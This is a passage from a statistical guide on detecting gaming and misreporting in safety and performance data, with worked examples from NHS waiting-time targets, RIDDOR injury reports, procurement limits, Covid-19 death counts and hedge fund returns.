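All the tests so far assume that the measurement is continuous, so that with enough data some records will be arbitrarily close to the threshold. Safety measurements often aren't recorded that way. If staff write down whole minutes, every call that took between 7:30 and 8:30 is recorded as exactly eight minutes. The successful side then has records at the threshold itself, but the nearest records on the late side are a full minute away. A line fitted to the successful side will be too high at the threshold, and the test will show a jump even if nobody cheated.

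Firmin proves that if a fixed share of records sits exactly on the threshold, the spacings test will almost certainly indicate a jump once the sample is large enough. This helps catch staff who typed "8:00" to hide late calls, but it is misleading if they were only rounding. Times recorded to the second can also cause problems, because the 30 nearest calls in the example above span only four or five distinct values on each side.

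Manipulation testing is still possible with such data but needs a different calculation. Cattaneo and colleagues point to Frandsen's 2017 test for measurements with separate, countable values. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) suggests that this test may be preferable when the measurement takes only a moderate number of values. The test compares the count at the threshold value with the counts at the values on either side. If honest counts followed a straight line, the threshold value would have a third of the total count across the three values. Real counts curve, so the analyst has to limit how much curvature the test allows, and *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) notes that she must choose this limit by hand.

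The choice of limit can change the result. Suppose a service records 500 calls at seven minutes, 600 at eight and 400 at nine. If an honest count at eight could exceed the average of its neighbours by at most 10%, no more than about 532 of the 1,500 calls should be at eight minutes, and 600 is more than three standard errors above that. If the limit is 30%, the figure rises to 591, and 600 is unremarkable. The counts at other whole minutes can help to set the limit, since they show how uneven the service's records are where there is no target. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) proposes an alternative based on digit frequencies.

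### When the jump and the gaming do not match

The test can miss manipulation that moves equal numbers of cases across the threshold in each direction. McCrary imagines teachers who know which pupils would benefit from summer school. They lower the marks of some who narrowly passed and raise the marks of an equal number who narrowly failed. They change many marks, but the density stays continuous, so the test detects nothing. This is less likely with safety figures, because most safety targets give staff a reason to move cases in only one direction. It could still happen where two rules create opposite incentives at the same value, for example if one department benefits when a case falls inside a limit and another benefits when it falls outside.

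A jump can also appear even when nobody controls which side of the threshold a case ends up on. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, give the example of an exam that only those who fail may retake. Candidates can't choose their new marks, so these spread out on both sides of the pass mark. But the retakes remove marks from just below the pass mark and none from just above it, which leaves a jump. Ishihara and Sawada distinguish this from the more familiar case in which someone sets the final score just inside the threshold, causing scores to pile up there.

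The same step would appear in safety data if a company repeated only the tests it failed and reported the latest result. Every record would be a true measurement, but the practice would still be gaming if the company presented the results as though it had run each test once, because repeating a failed test does not make the product safer. An auditor could check for this by asking for the results of all attempts.

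### Why smoothness has to be assumed

Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, prove a limit on tests for a spike at a single known value. Their honest case is any distribution whose cumulative distribution function is continuously differentiable, meaning that its density has no spikes or steps. In the alternative case, a positive share of records sits exactly at that value, and the function is continuously differentiable everywhere else.

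A smooth distribution can imitate any such spike with a very narrow, very tall hill in the same place. As the hill narrows, the smooth distribution converges in distribution to the one with the spike. The theorem applies to tests that are almost surely continuous under the alternative, meaning that a tiny change in the data would not reverse the verdict, except for data sets that have zero probability. Such a test's chance of detecting any spike is no higher than its worst false-positive rate across all smooth distributions. If an auditor insists on at most 5% false positives for every smooth curve, however steep, she will detect a real spike at most 5% of the time.

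The first of two solutions is to use a test that is not continuous in this sense. Bertanha and Moreira give the example of a test that rejects honest reporting if any record exactly equals the suspicious value. Under their assumptions, this test never gives a false positive, because a continuous measurement has zero probability of equalling any exact value. If a share δ of the distribution is at that value, the test detects the spike in n records with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a spike of 1% and 500 records, that is more than 99%. But a single time rounded to the suspicious value would also cause a rejection, so the test is of little use with real response times.

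The other way is to assume a limit on how steep the distribution of honestly reported figures can be. The theorem concerns spikes, but tests for jumps need a limit too. Bugni and Canay point out that for any sample size, some smooth but very steep density looks just like a discontinuous one. An ambulance auditor can defend a limit, because it is hard to see what would make honestly recorded arrivals 30% rarer within a few seconds. A limit is harder to defend for a new indicator whose usual distribution nobody has studied.

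### Hospitals at the 92% line

A density test can also use one figure per organisation, if there are enough organisations. In 2012, the English NHS introduced a standard that at least 92% of patients on a hospital trust's waiting list should have been waiting less than 18 weeks since referral. Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, tested for a jump at 92%. They calculated each trust's percentage at the end of each month from January 2016 to September 2021, covering 128 to 139 trusts a year, and applied Cattaneo and colleagues' test to each financial year.

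| Financial year | Median share waiting under 18 weeks | t at 92% | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 (3 months) | 92% | 6.32 | <0.001 |
| 2016/17 | 92% | 9.22 | <0.001 |
| 2017/18 | 91% | 9.53 | <0.001 |
| 2018/19 | 89% | 8.66 | <0.001 |
| 2019/20 | 85% | 6.77 | <0.001 |
| 2020/21 | 64% | 1.86 | 0.063 |
| 2021/22 (6 months) | 70% | 1.70 | 0.090 |

The p-values probably overstate the evidence. The test assumes independent records, but a trust that is at 92% in May is likely to be near 92% in June. In the worst case, twelve months from one trust would give no more information than one month, and t would shrink by a factor of about 3.5. It would then be about 2.7 for 2016/17, which is still significant, and just under 2 for 2019/20. So even in the worst case, the jump is convincing for most of the years before the pandemic.

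Trusts initially faced fines of up to 2.5% of their healthcare income for missing the standard. The NHS formally dropped the fines in 2017/18, but the jump remained. Quinn and colleagues suggest that trusts did not want to compare badly with their peers, and regulators could still mark them down. The spike in the histograms became slightly smaller. Although t was slightly higher in 2017/18, it depends on the number of trusts near the threshold as well as the size of the jump, so the increase does not mean that trusts gamed more.

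During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals postponed so much planned treatment that almost no trust could reach 92%. A trust at 64% gains nothing from moving a few patients, so the incentive to do so disappeared. The test also lost most of its data. Its bandwidth was about 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points on each side of 92% before the pandemic, but in the last two years it had to be more than seven points to include enough trusts. The results for those years are therefore weak evidence that trusts had stopped responding to targets, and they give no reason to think that trusts' records had become more accurate.

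The data do not show how trusts reached the 92% target. A trust with 20,000 patients on its list, 91.5% of whom have waited less than 18 weeks, can reach it by taking only 109 of its longest-waiting patients off the list. The effect on the percentage is the same whether the trust treats them, finds that they no longer need treatment or wrongly deletes them. Quinn and colleagues think that trusts may have chosen whom to treat by the target instead of by clinical need, but they also allow for manipulated data and had no patient records to distinguish the two.

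They repeated the test for 13 types of treatment, and the evidence was less consistent. Nine had a p-value below 0.05 in 2016/17, and three did the following year. In the two pandemic years, three of the 22 available results were below 0.05, when chance would produce about one. Each type of treatment has fewer patients and fewer usable observations near the threshold, so these results are weak evidence of which departments responded to the target.

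A stronger test, used in the Colombian purchasing study, checks whether the jump moves when the target does. Quinn and colleagues cite earlier research on flu vaccination among NHS staff, which found that trusts clustered just above the target and that the cluster moved as the government changed the target from year to year.

Cancer waiting times show that a target does not always produce a clear jump. English hospital trusts had to treat 85% of patients within 62 days of an urgent referral. The same test, applied to their monthly figures from April 2010 to January 2023, showed a significant jump at 85% in every financial year, including the pandemic years. Trusts also had to see 93% of urgently referred patients within two weeks and start treating 96% of patients within 31 days of deciding on treatment. Each of these two standards had a significant jump in only three of the 13 years.

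Several differences could explain this. The 62-day standard carried a larger penalty than the two-week one, and it covers a longer path through the hospital, which gives managers more points at which to speed up a case. The 62-day standard was also harder to meet than the 31-day one. For most of the period, trusts treated 98% or 99% of patients within 31 days, so few needed extra cases to reach the 96% target. Their average first fell below 96% in 2022/23, one of the three years with a significant jump. In the other two, trusts were comfortably above the target, so their margin above it cannot be the whole explanation.

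Small numbers of patients could also contribute to the jump at 85%. A trust that treats 20 cancer patients in a month can score 80%, 85% or 90% but nothing in between, which causes the same problem as rounded records. Repeating the test without the smallest trusts would show how much of the jump depends on them.

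## Cases that disappear at a reporting cutoff

A case on the favourable side of a reporting cutoff never enters the dataset, whereas an ambulance call that misses its target by taking nine minutes stays in the data. For example, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR) require British employers to report a worker's injury only if it is fatal, is on a list of serious types, or keeps the worker from normal duties for more than seven days. Employers reported 59,219 non-fatal injuries to employees in 2024/25, according to *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026) by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. An employer who falsely records a nine-day absence as seven days removes the injury from that count.

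An ordinary density test cannot detect this, because no cases are recorded on the unreported side of the cutoff whether or not anyone cheats. An analyst could look for a shortage of injuries just above seven days, but she would have to guess the expected number from the longer absences. She cannot do this with RIDDOR data, because employers do not have to state how many days the worker missed, as HSE's *Evaluation of trends in RIDDOR reportable injury data* explains.

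Colombian public purchasing shows how faint the evidence can be on the reportable side alone. Its records cover both sides of the legal limits. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found an excess of 49,631 purchases just below the small-purchase limit, which made up 86% of all purchases within 5% below the limit. Of the excess purchases, 12,561 were exactly at the limit, which the law allows. Excluding them leaves an excess of 37,070.

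In three of the five budget groups of public bodies, the excess below the limit was 39,691 purchases, but only 1,913 were missing from values up to 4% above it. The other missing purchases were spread over values up to 50% above the limit, too thinly to leave an obvious gap. If the government had published only the purchases above the limit, a curve fitted to them would tend to follow the reduced counts and miss much of the shortage.

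An analyst can make up for the missing data on one side of the cutoff by finding a second source, using a change in the cutoff, or examining the size of the organisations that have to report.

### Hospital patients and household surveys

For *An investigation of reporting of workplace accidents under RIDDOR*, Davies, Kemp and Frostick (2007) interviewed 581 people who came to a Liverpool hospital with work injuries, and later established how much work 488 of them had missed. At the time, the reporting cutoff was more than three days. By the patients' accounts, 224 injuries were reportable because of time off, reduced duties or the type of injury. The researchers searched HSE's national records for each patient by name, age, sex and accident date, and found reports for 68 of the 224, or 30%.

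This reveals many missing reports but little about why they are missing. Time off work was the main reason employers reported an injury, and HSE notes that they tended not to report major injuries with short absences. We would expect this if many employers wrongly believed that only time off mattered. An employer trying to hide injuries would have just as much reason to hide injuries that led to long absences. Employers also reported five injuries that, according to the patients, did not need reporting.

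The patients' answers cover absences on both sides of the cutoff, so they can also show whether employers brought people back to work just in time to avoid a report. Thirty-four patients missed two days, 25 missed three and 14 missed four. The numbers were already falling before the cutoff, and if they had kept falling at the same rate, about 18 patients would have missed four days. Chance would produce 14 or fewer about a fifth of the time, so the drop after three days is only weak evidence of early returns.

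A more direct test would compare reporting rates by length of absence. The rate should rise gradually as injuries get worse if employers are careless, but dip just above the cutoff if they are shaving days off absences. The Liverpool study was too small for this test. To have an 80% chance of detecting that employers reported 15% of four-day injuries instead of 30%, it would have needed about 65 patients with four-day absences, which means more than 2,000 patients in all.

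The Labour Force Survey, a household survey that includes questions about workers' injuries, provides a second source at the national level. Its questions match the RIDDOR rules, and HSE's *RIDDOR Background Quality Report* (2025) uses it to estimate that employers report about half of the non-fatal employee injuries they should. The survey doesn't show which reports are missing, but it shows how injuries divide between short and long absences.

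Government agencies and insurers in the United States often judge surgery by the share of patients who die within 30 days of the operation. A death on day 31 does not count, but it remains in the hospital's records, which can serve as a second source. If staff kept dying patients on life support until the limit had passed, deaths in those records should rise just after day 30.

Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal changes in survival after cardiac surgery*, found an abrupt increase in deaths at day 30 that had no clear biological cause. They suggested that doctors might be responding to the indicator, but called for more research. The 95% confidence interval for the timing of the increase ran from day 20 to day 35, so it may have begun well before the 30-day limit, which the indicator would not explain.

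Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*, looked for the same increase in 1,725,291 surgical admissions to 158 US hospitals. They compared each hospital's death rate on days 26 to 30 with its rate on days 31 to 35. Because they tested so many hospitals, they required a p-value of 0.00029 or less, and no hospital met that threshold.

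The test may have been unable to reach the significance threshold. As described, it seems to have compared only the ranks of five daily death rates before the 30-day limit and five after it, so even if all five later rates were higher, the p-value would be about 0.008. The survival curve for all the hospitals combined is better evidence. It showed no dramatic increase in deaths around day 30, though it leaves out patients who died after going home or moving to another facility. Qiu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of heart bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, which found no increase either.

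### When the cutoff moves

In April 2012 Britain raised the RIDDOR cutoff for reporting injuries from more than three days off work to more than seven. If employers were equally likely to report short and long absences, the number of reports should have fallen by the share of injuries that caused four to seven days off. HSE estimated that share from the Labour Force Survey before the change. Fidderman writes in *RIDDOR reporting under review* that HSE expected 28.3% fewer reports, a drop of 27,245 from the 96,271 over-three-day injuries that employers had reported in 2009/10. HSE's *Effect on RIDDOR statistics following recent legal and system changes* puts the actual fall at around 29%. Reports of major injuries, which employers had to make however long the absence, did not noticeably change, so a general decline in reporting is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

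The prediction was accurate, but this is weaker evidence of honest reporting than it looks. Suppose 100 injuries were reportable under the old rule, and 28 of them caused four to seven days off. The table shows what happens if employers hide seven injuries just above whichever cutoff is in force.

| Injuries hidden | Reports before | Reports after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 72 | 28% |
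| 7 before the change only | 93 | 72 | 23% |
| 7 after the change only | 100 | 65 | 35% |
| 7 before and 7 after | 93 | 65 | 30% |

If employers hid the same number of injuries before and after, the fall would be almost the same as if they had hidden none. The 29% figure therefore makes a large change in their behaviour unlikely, but they could still have been steadily hiding injuries near the cutoff.

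Two other changes limit the period an analyst can compare. Employers began reporting almost entirely online in September 2011, and in October 2013 a new list of serious injuries replaced the old one. The new list reduced reports of serious injuries by around 10%, and some of the injuries it dropped became over-seven-day cases.

The lengths of individual absences would allow a sharper test. A study commissioned by HSE sampled reports from the first half of 2012, before and after the April change, and asked the injured workers how many days they had missed. If employers were shortening absences to avoid reporting them, such data should show too few absences of just over three days before the change and too few of just over seven days after it. Employers must still record over-three-day injuries, so an inspector who visits a workplace can check whether too many absences of four to seven days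 end on day seven.

In Colombia, the limits changed each January and the pile-up moved with them. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also found small spikes exactly at the limit among types of purchase it did not apply to, probably because officials used the figure as a convenient budget. They estimate that this habit accounts for roughly a tenth of the effect.

In Chile, researchers estimated that there were 1,017 extra tenders just below one limit while it was in force. After the government abolished the limit in 2024, the estimate was −49 with a standard error of 31, which shows no sign of bunching. In December 2024, Chile also raised the ceiling for a simpler form of direct purchase. The monthly number of tenders in the newly eligible range fell from 4,775 to 837 because buyers moved these purchases to the simpler procedure. Someone with only the tender records could have mistaken this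 change for a fall in government purchasing.

The same method would suit damage thresholds. US railways must report train accidents that cause damage above a dollar threshold, which the regulator raises from time to time. If railways understate their repair estimates, the shortage of reported accidents just above the threshold should move when the threshold does, while clusters at round amounts should stay where they are. An auditor could also compare the estimates with the final bills. In Colombia, 46.2% of the purchases that officials had manipulated to fall below the higher limit, for open tenders, ended up above it after additions to the contract.

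### A cutoff that is supposed to be secret

People can only avoid a cutoff deliberately if they know where it is. Colombia's limits are public, but the money-laundering alert thresholds that Jensen and colleagues studied are secret, so a cluster of transactions just below one of them would suggest a leak. The bank has records of all its transactions, so it can see those on both sides of a threshold.

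The bank's data showed no such pile-up, but the fitted curve was less reliable on real transactions than on simulated ones. For one type of transaction, with about 50,000 a year, the estimated share that launderers had split was −0.97% or −3.22%, depending on the window. A negative share is impossible, so the curve was wrong by more than the 0.5% of splitting the method could detect in simulations. For the other type, with about 250,000 transactions, the estimates ranged from −0.46% to 0.12%, and none was significantly above zero.

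The bank stopped using the first type's threshold in 2020 or 2021, which let Jensen and colleagues run a test without fitting a curve. They compared transactions from the threshold's last month with those from the same period a year later, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test found no significant difference (p = 0.26), and two months of data gave the same result. Longer periods did show a difference, but the researchers think a COVID-19 lockdown during those periods caused it.

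This test would also have missed small-scale splitting. At the 2019 volume of about 4,000 transactions a month, the gap would have to reach about three percentage points to be significant. The results are evidence against widespread splitting, but a few launderers could have known the threshold without affecting either test.

### The size of the reporting organisation

Some reporting rules depend on the organisation rather than the incident. For instance, US employers with ten or fewer employees are generally exempt from keeping injury logs. Exempt firms still appear in payroll and tax records, so an analyst can run a density test on the number of employees, using a version designed for whole numbers.

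Too many firms with ten employees and too few with 11 would suggest that some firms stay small, or claim to, to avoid having to keep injury logs. Rounding could produce the same pattern, as could other laws that may start to apply at a similar size, so the analyst should also check for pile-ups at 20 and 30 employees and in industries that are exempt at any size. Even a clear result would not show whether firms just above the limit hide injuries. To find that out, she would need a second source, such as workers' compensation claims.

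The employer's size should come from a source other than the injury report. Fidderman notes that 40% of the 105,000 over-three-day reports in 2008/09 did not state it. Of those that did, 58% came from organisations with more than 200 employees, which made up only 0.6% of British organisations. Large organisations have far more workers who can get hurt, so this does not show that small firms hid their injuries. The Liverpool study has a little direct evidence: self-employed people had reported two of their 15 reportable injuries (13%), compared with 32% for employers, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

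Organisations may also misstate their size. In Colombia a public body's budget determines its purchasing limits, and the bodies themselves declared most of the limits used in the study. Where Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño could check the declared limits against budget records, 92% matched. The pile-up was smaller but still large when they used only limits derived from budget records.

### Deadlines and the date of discovery

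Reports often pile up just before a deadline, and the rules themselves can cause this. When Britain proposed the seven-day cutoff, employers had ten days from the accident to send a report. Fidderman pointed out that they would not know an injury was reportable until day eight. Even prompt employers would therefore have had to send these reports on days eight, nine and ten. The *Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences (Amendment) Regulations 2012* extended the deadline to 15 days. Some employers HSE interviewed about the change worried that with more time people might forget to report at all.

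A pile-up on the last permitted day shows that people know the deadline and work towards it, but not that they falsified any dates. Colombia bans most direct contracting, in which officials choose a supplier without competition, for about four months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that in the last two weeks before the ban, officials signed about three times as many of these contracts as in the same weeks of other years. During the ban, the number was 95% lower. Because they had only four election years to study, they repeated the calculation for all 1,001 possible choices of four years out of 14, and the real election years gave the most extreme result.

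This pattern could come from an honest rush to sign contracts early, which is legal, or from signing them late and backdating them. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs a time that the signatory cannot change, such as when a regulator's computer received the document. If many documents dated on the last day arrived a week later, backdating is a plausible explanation, but so is slow paperwork.

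A time of receipt shows only when the delay ended. RIDDOR's deadline runs from the accident, which usually has a definite date. Many other rules, including some laws on AI incidents, count from when the organisation discovers the problem, and the organisation itself may decide when that was. Suppose the deadline is 15 days after discovery. An engineer notices a fault on 1 March, a manager confirms it on 16 March, and the company reports it on 30 March. The report is on time if discovery means the manager's confirmation, 14 days earlier, but two weeks late if it means the engineer's observation, 29 days earlier.

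This has the same effect as the ambulance services' late clocks, and it need not leave a pile-up at the deadline. A company that sets each discovery date exactly 15 days before its report will produce a pile-up at day 15, but one that always sets it two days before will look unusually prompt. The auditor should measure the whole delay from the event to the regulator's receipt of the report. If that delay is growing while the delay after "discovery" stays short, the discovery dates need checking. Some faults do take months to notice, so she would also need emails, repair requests or system logs showing when staff first knew.

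Some reports also arrive after the figures are published. HSE first publishes each year's injury figures as provisional and revises them a year later, partly to include late reports. The revision typically adds 1% to 2%. An organisation whose figures regularly rise by much more than that has been getting credit for first figures that were too low, whether or not it delayed the reports on purpose.

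## Figures that vary too little

The earlier tests need a threshold, such as a target or reporting cutoff. Without one, an analyst can still check whether monthly totals vary as much as chance should make them. Someone who invents figures, or adjusts them to look steady, may leave out the ups and downs of honest counts. The result is underdispersion, or less variation between periods or units than chance alone would produce.

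The variance of a Poisson count, which is its average squared deviation from the mean, equals the mean. In an interval so short that it has only a tiny probability q of one incident, the count has a mean of q and a variance of q(1 − q), which is almost exactly q. If incidents are independent, the variances of these intervals add up over a month just as the means do, so the two totals are the same. If a factory averages 40 incidents a month, its monthly count should have a variance of about 40 and a standard deviation of about 6.3, the square root of 40. The count should be below 34 or above 46 in about three months out of ten.

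The variance of an observed proportion is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true proportion and n is the number of cases. If inspectors check 400 machines a month and 90% pass on average, the standard deviation of the monthly pass rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points.

### The dispersion index

The dispersion index compares the variation in a series of counts with the Poisson expectation. Let xᵢ be the count in period i and x̄ the average count:

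D = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / x̄

If the counts are independent and share the same average, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, the standard distribution for sums of squared chance deviations. For k periods, it has k − 1 degrees of freedom because the analyst calculates the average from the same data. D should then be close to k − 1, and a value far above that means that the counts vary too much. An auditor looking for smoothing uses the lower tail, because a value far below k − 1 means that the counts vary too little.

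Suppose the factory reports these monthly counts: 39, 41, 40, 42, 38, 40, 41, 39, 40, 41, 39, 40. They total 480, an average of 40. The squared deviations add up to 14, so the index D is 14/40 = 0.35. With 11 degrees of freedom, an honestly reported series would have a D of around 11, and only 5% of such series would fall below 4.6. The probability of a D of 0.35 or less is about 2 in 10 million. The chi-squared distribution only approximates the distribution of D for whole-number counts, but listing every way to divide 480 incidents this evenly gives a similar probability, about 3 in 10 million.

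For proportions, the analyst divides the squared deviations by p(1 − p)/n instead of by the average. If the machines' monthly pass rates had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over a year, instead of the 1.5 expected by chance, the index would be 1.2. The probability of an index that low or lower by chance is about 1 in 7,000.

### Covid-19 deaths in Russia

In *Underdispersion*, Kobak (2022) used the same reasoning to screen the daily Covid-19 cases and deaths that 237 countries and territories reported to the World Health Organization. In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 deaths. The mean is 794.7 and the variance is 10.6, whereas a Poisson distribution with that mean would have a variance of about 795. Kobak simulated a million weeks with the same mean, and only seven had a variance that low. The dispersion index gives a similar probability,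 about 1 in 100,000. The variance of US deaths that week was 82 times the mean.

Kobak tested each of 100 weeks separately and flagged a country if at least 15 weeks were significant at the 5% level, or at least four in a row. A genuine Poisson series would meet this rule with probability 0.0007, so there should be almost no false alarms even among 237 countries. The rule flagged 17 countries for their deaths and three more for their cases. Within Russia it flagged 82 of 85 regions, many of them for much longer than the 12 weeks flagged in the national series. It flagged none of the 60 US public health jurisdictions.

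The regional results are more informative than the national ones because an epidemic's growth can hide smoothing in large totals. If a series averages 800 deaths a day and grows by 2% a day, the trend alone adds about 1,200 to the variance over a week, which is more than the Poisson variance of 800. In a region that averages ten deaths a day, the same growth adds only about 0.2 to a Poisson variance of ten.

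Kobak's main supporting evidence is excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above a baseline. Dividing it by reported Covid-19 deaths gives an undercount ratio, which is around 1 or lower where reporting is reliable. Of the ten countries with the highest ratios, the screen had flagged the top eight. The ratio was above 10 in six of the flagged countries, including Belarus, Egypt and Nicaragua, and between 3.5 and 10 in Russia. Across 113 countries, undercounting and underdispersion were moderately correlated (0.41). The screen also flagged Lebanon, Mongolia and Qatar, which did not have a large undercount.

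Undercounting alone does not make a series smooth. If clerks miss three in four deaths at random, the recorded counts still follow a Poisson distribution. If an official divides each day's true count by four, the mean is divided by four and the variance by 16, leaving the variance at a quarter of the mean. Even that could not explain the Russian week, when the variance was one seventy-fifth of the mean.

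Kobak concludes that deliberate tampering is the most likely explanation, but allows that somebody may have moved deaths between days without meaning to mislead. Moving deaths within a week would not change the weekly total, so he also tested weekly totals, in blocks of ten weeks. Only Belarus and Nicaragua stood out. Nicaragua had reported exactly one death a week since the beginning of 2021. If ten deaths fell at random over ten weeks, there would be one in each week only about once in 2,800 times. The weekly test does not rule out tampering in the other countries, because the rise and fall of an epidemic over ten weeks can easily hide smoothed totals.

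### Innocent reasons for a smooth series

A capacity limit can flatten a count without any dishonesty. If a laboratory can process 500 samples a day and has a backlog, it will report about 500 results every day. Kobak considers this unlikely for most of the flagged countries. The smoothness was mostly in deaths, which were far fewer than cases, and it often occurred when a country was reporting fewer than it had before. A series limited by capacity should be flat only near its maximum, and the backlog should grow during the flat period.

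Inspection quotas also keep counts steady. If a regulator plans 40 inspections a month, a steady count of 40 shows only that inspectors followed the plan. The number of sites that fail should still vary, so an auditor should test that number instead. But if inspectors return to the same 40 sites every month, the number of failures may also vary less than the formula predicts, because most sites will get the same result as last time.

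Batch entry can smooth a series or make it more uneven. If a clerk receives 70 reports on Friday, entering them all at once creates a spike, while entering ten a day over the next week creates a flat line. Software that divides a weekly total by seven also creates a flat line. If the way the data were entered is the only cause of the flatness, adding the daily figures into weekly totals should restore the normal variation.

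Organisations also publish moving averages, in which each figure averages several periods. A three-month moving average of Poisson counts has a variance only a third of its mean. Successive figures are also strongly correlated, because they share two of their three months. Figures made up one at a time around a fixed value need not have this correlation, so its presence can help to identify an undisclosed moving average.

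Cumulative totals are smoother still, since each day's total includes the previous day's. *Modeling Latent Underdispersion with Discrete Order Statistics* (2025) forecast cumulative Covid-19 cases in US counties using a model that allowed for underdispersion, and its forecasts were concentrated more tightly around the true counts than a Poisson model's. Cumulative totals can vary this little without tampering, so an analyst should subtract each total from the next before testing the series.

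### Smooth returns at hedge funds

Researchers have studied smoothing most closely at hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. Managers report their own monthly returns, and steady returns attract investors. Analysts cannot work out in advance how much returns should vary, as they can with counts, so the research relies on other signs of smoothing.

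Bollen and Krepely (2006), in *A screen for fraudulent return smoothing in the hedge fund industry*, describe a manager who reports a weighted average of this month's true return and earlier ones:

Reported return = θ₀Rₜ + θ₁Rₜ₋₁ + … + θₖRₜ₋ₖ

Here Rₜ is the true return in month t, and the weights θ add up to 1. If true returns are independent with variance σ², the reported variance is σ² multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. A manager who reports half of each return immediately and the other half the following month halves the reported variance. The average return stays the same, so the fund looks just as profitable and much safer. The reported returns also have a serial correlation of 0.5 between consecutive months.

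Serial correlation is weak evidence of fraud, because honest managers can also produce it when they have to estimate the value of rarely traded assets from old prices. Almost 40% of the funds that specialised in distressed companies or emerging markets had significant serial correlation. Bollen and Krepely therefore looked for a more specific pattern, in which a manager reports gains at once but spreads losses over several months. This makes the serial correlation stronger after bad months than after good ones.

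They took the idea partly from the case of currency traders at National Australia Bank, who used false transactions to hide losses. In October 2002 the traders earned 8.9 million Australian dollars but reported less than 1 million, because they used the rest to cancel an earlier overstatement. In five other months they reported a profit when they had made a loss. In January 2004 the bank announced losses of 360 million dollars.

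The screen flagged 4% to 5% of 3,689 hedge funds, depending on the market data used. It flagged less than 1% of 5,458 mutual funds, whose managers have much less freedom to choose valuations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment funds, had brought fraud cases against 18 of the hedge funds with enough data, and the screen flagged five of them (28%). If fraud were unrelated to the pattern, the screen would flag five or more of the 18 only about once in 700 times. But with so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 53%. The later *Conditional Return Smoothing in the Hedge Fund Industry* (2009) calls the pattern a leading indicator of fraud.

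*Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (Bollen and Pool, 2012) found that funds charged with offences such as overvaluation or running a Ponzi scheme showed warning signs more often than other funds. The signs included too few losses, too many repeated returns and returns unrelated to any known investment strategy. *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (Luce, 2019) reports that the data covered 8,770 funds, 195 of which had faced SEC action or investor lawsuits. Of the funds charged with reporting violations, 51% had returns that looked unrelated to any strategy, compared with 23% of funds without known problems.

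The researchers also combined the signs into a single risk score. Bilney (2013), in a summary of the study for investment professionals, writes that almost half of the funds with a reporting violation scored higher than 90% of the funds without known problems. That makes the score useful for choosing which funds to investigate, but most funds scoring above that level would have no known case against them. Even if all 195 problem funds had reporting violations, about 97 of them would score that high, along with about 857 funds without known problems. Some of those 857 may have been undetected frauds, as Bollen suggests in Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010).

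Unusually smooth figures preceded at least one financial scandal. AIJ, a Japanese investment firm, claimed to have earned its clients 241% since 2002. In 2009, three years before the scandal broke, an industry newsletter warned that AIJ's returns were "unnaturally stable", according to Vanderbilt University's *do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud* (2012). A single case chosen in hindsight is weak evidence of how often such warnings are right.

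### The missing small losses

Hedge funds also report far fewer small losses than small gains, which leaves a jump in the distribution of returns at zero. *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* (Bollen and Pool, 2009) found that the jump disappeared when returns were combined into two-month periods, which suggests that funds lost small gains soon after reporting them. The jump was also absent in the three months before an audit. The paper concludes that temporarily overstated returns cause at least part of the jump.

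Jorion and Schwarz, in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?*, showed that managers' fees can create the same jump. Many funds take a share of any profit but none of a loss. If the share is 20%, a gain of 0.5% becomes 0.4%, so the fee moves gains closer to zero but leaves losses unchanged. The density of returns just above zero becomes 1.25 times the density just below it. Funds without such fees had no jump until Jorion and Schwarz subtracted hypothetical fees from their returns. When they added the real fees back to the returns of funds that charged them, the jump vanished among funds that mainly trade shares, and shrank but remained among funds with assets that are harder to trade. *Discontinuities in Returns* (2021) traces the jump in another set of funds to income from their assets, such as cash payments, which managers do not control.

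These explanations make the jump poor evidence against any particular fund, but fees alone do not explain why it disappears before audits. Honigsberg (2019) found that suspicious patterns, including the jump, became less common among funds that newly had to disclose more about their governance, relative to funds already under the rules. Fees alone probably do not explain that decline either, because a disclosure rule should not change how fees are calculated.

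Market prices provide a more direct check because fund advisers don't control them. *The Valuation of Hedge Funds' Equity Positions* (Cici, Kempf and Puetz, 2010) compared the values that advisers reported for their shares with closing prices. About 7% of the values differed. Advisers with larger differences also had smoother returns and a bigger jump at zero in the distribution of those returns, which supports using both signs as clues to misvaluation.

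### Why honest incidents usually vary too much

Real incident counts are usually overdispersed, meaning that their variance is larger than their mean. This can happen because one faulty part causes several accidents, activity varies with the seasons, or offices that close at weekends report more on Mondays. *Monitoring the COVID-19 epidemic with nationwide telecommunication data* (2021) found substantial overdispersion in both Covid-19 cases and the number of trips people made.

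Clustering increases the variance of incident counts. If incidents arrive in groups of three, and the number of groups follows a Poisson distribution, the variance of the incident count is three times its mean. Roukema's *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* (2020) models infections this way, with a different group size for each country. In most countries the daily counts varied more than a Poisson distribution would predict, according to a reviewer's summary in PeerJ's *Review History*.

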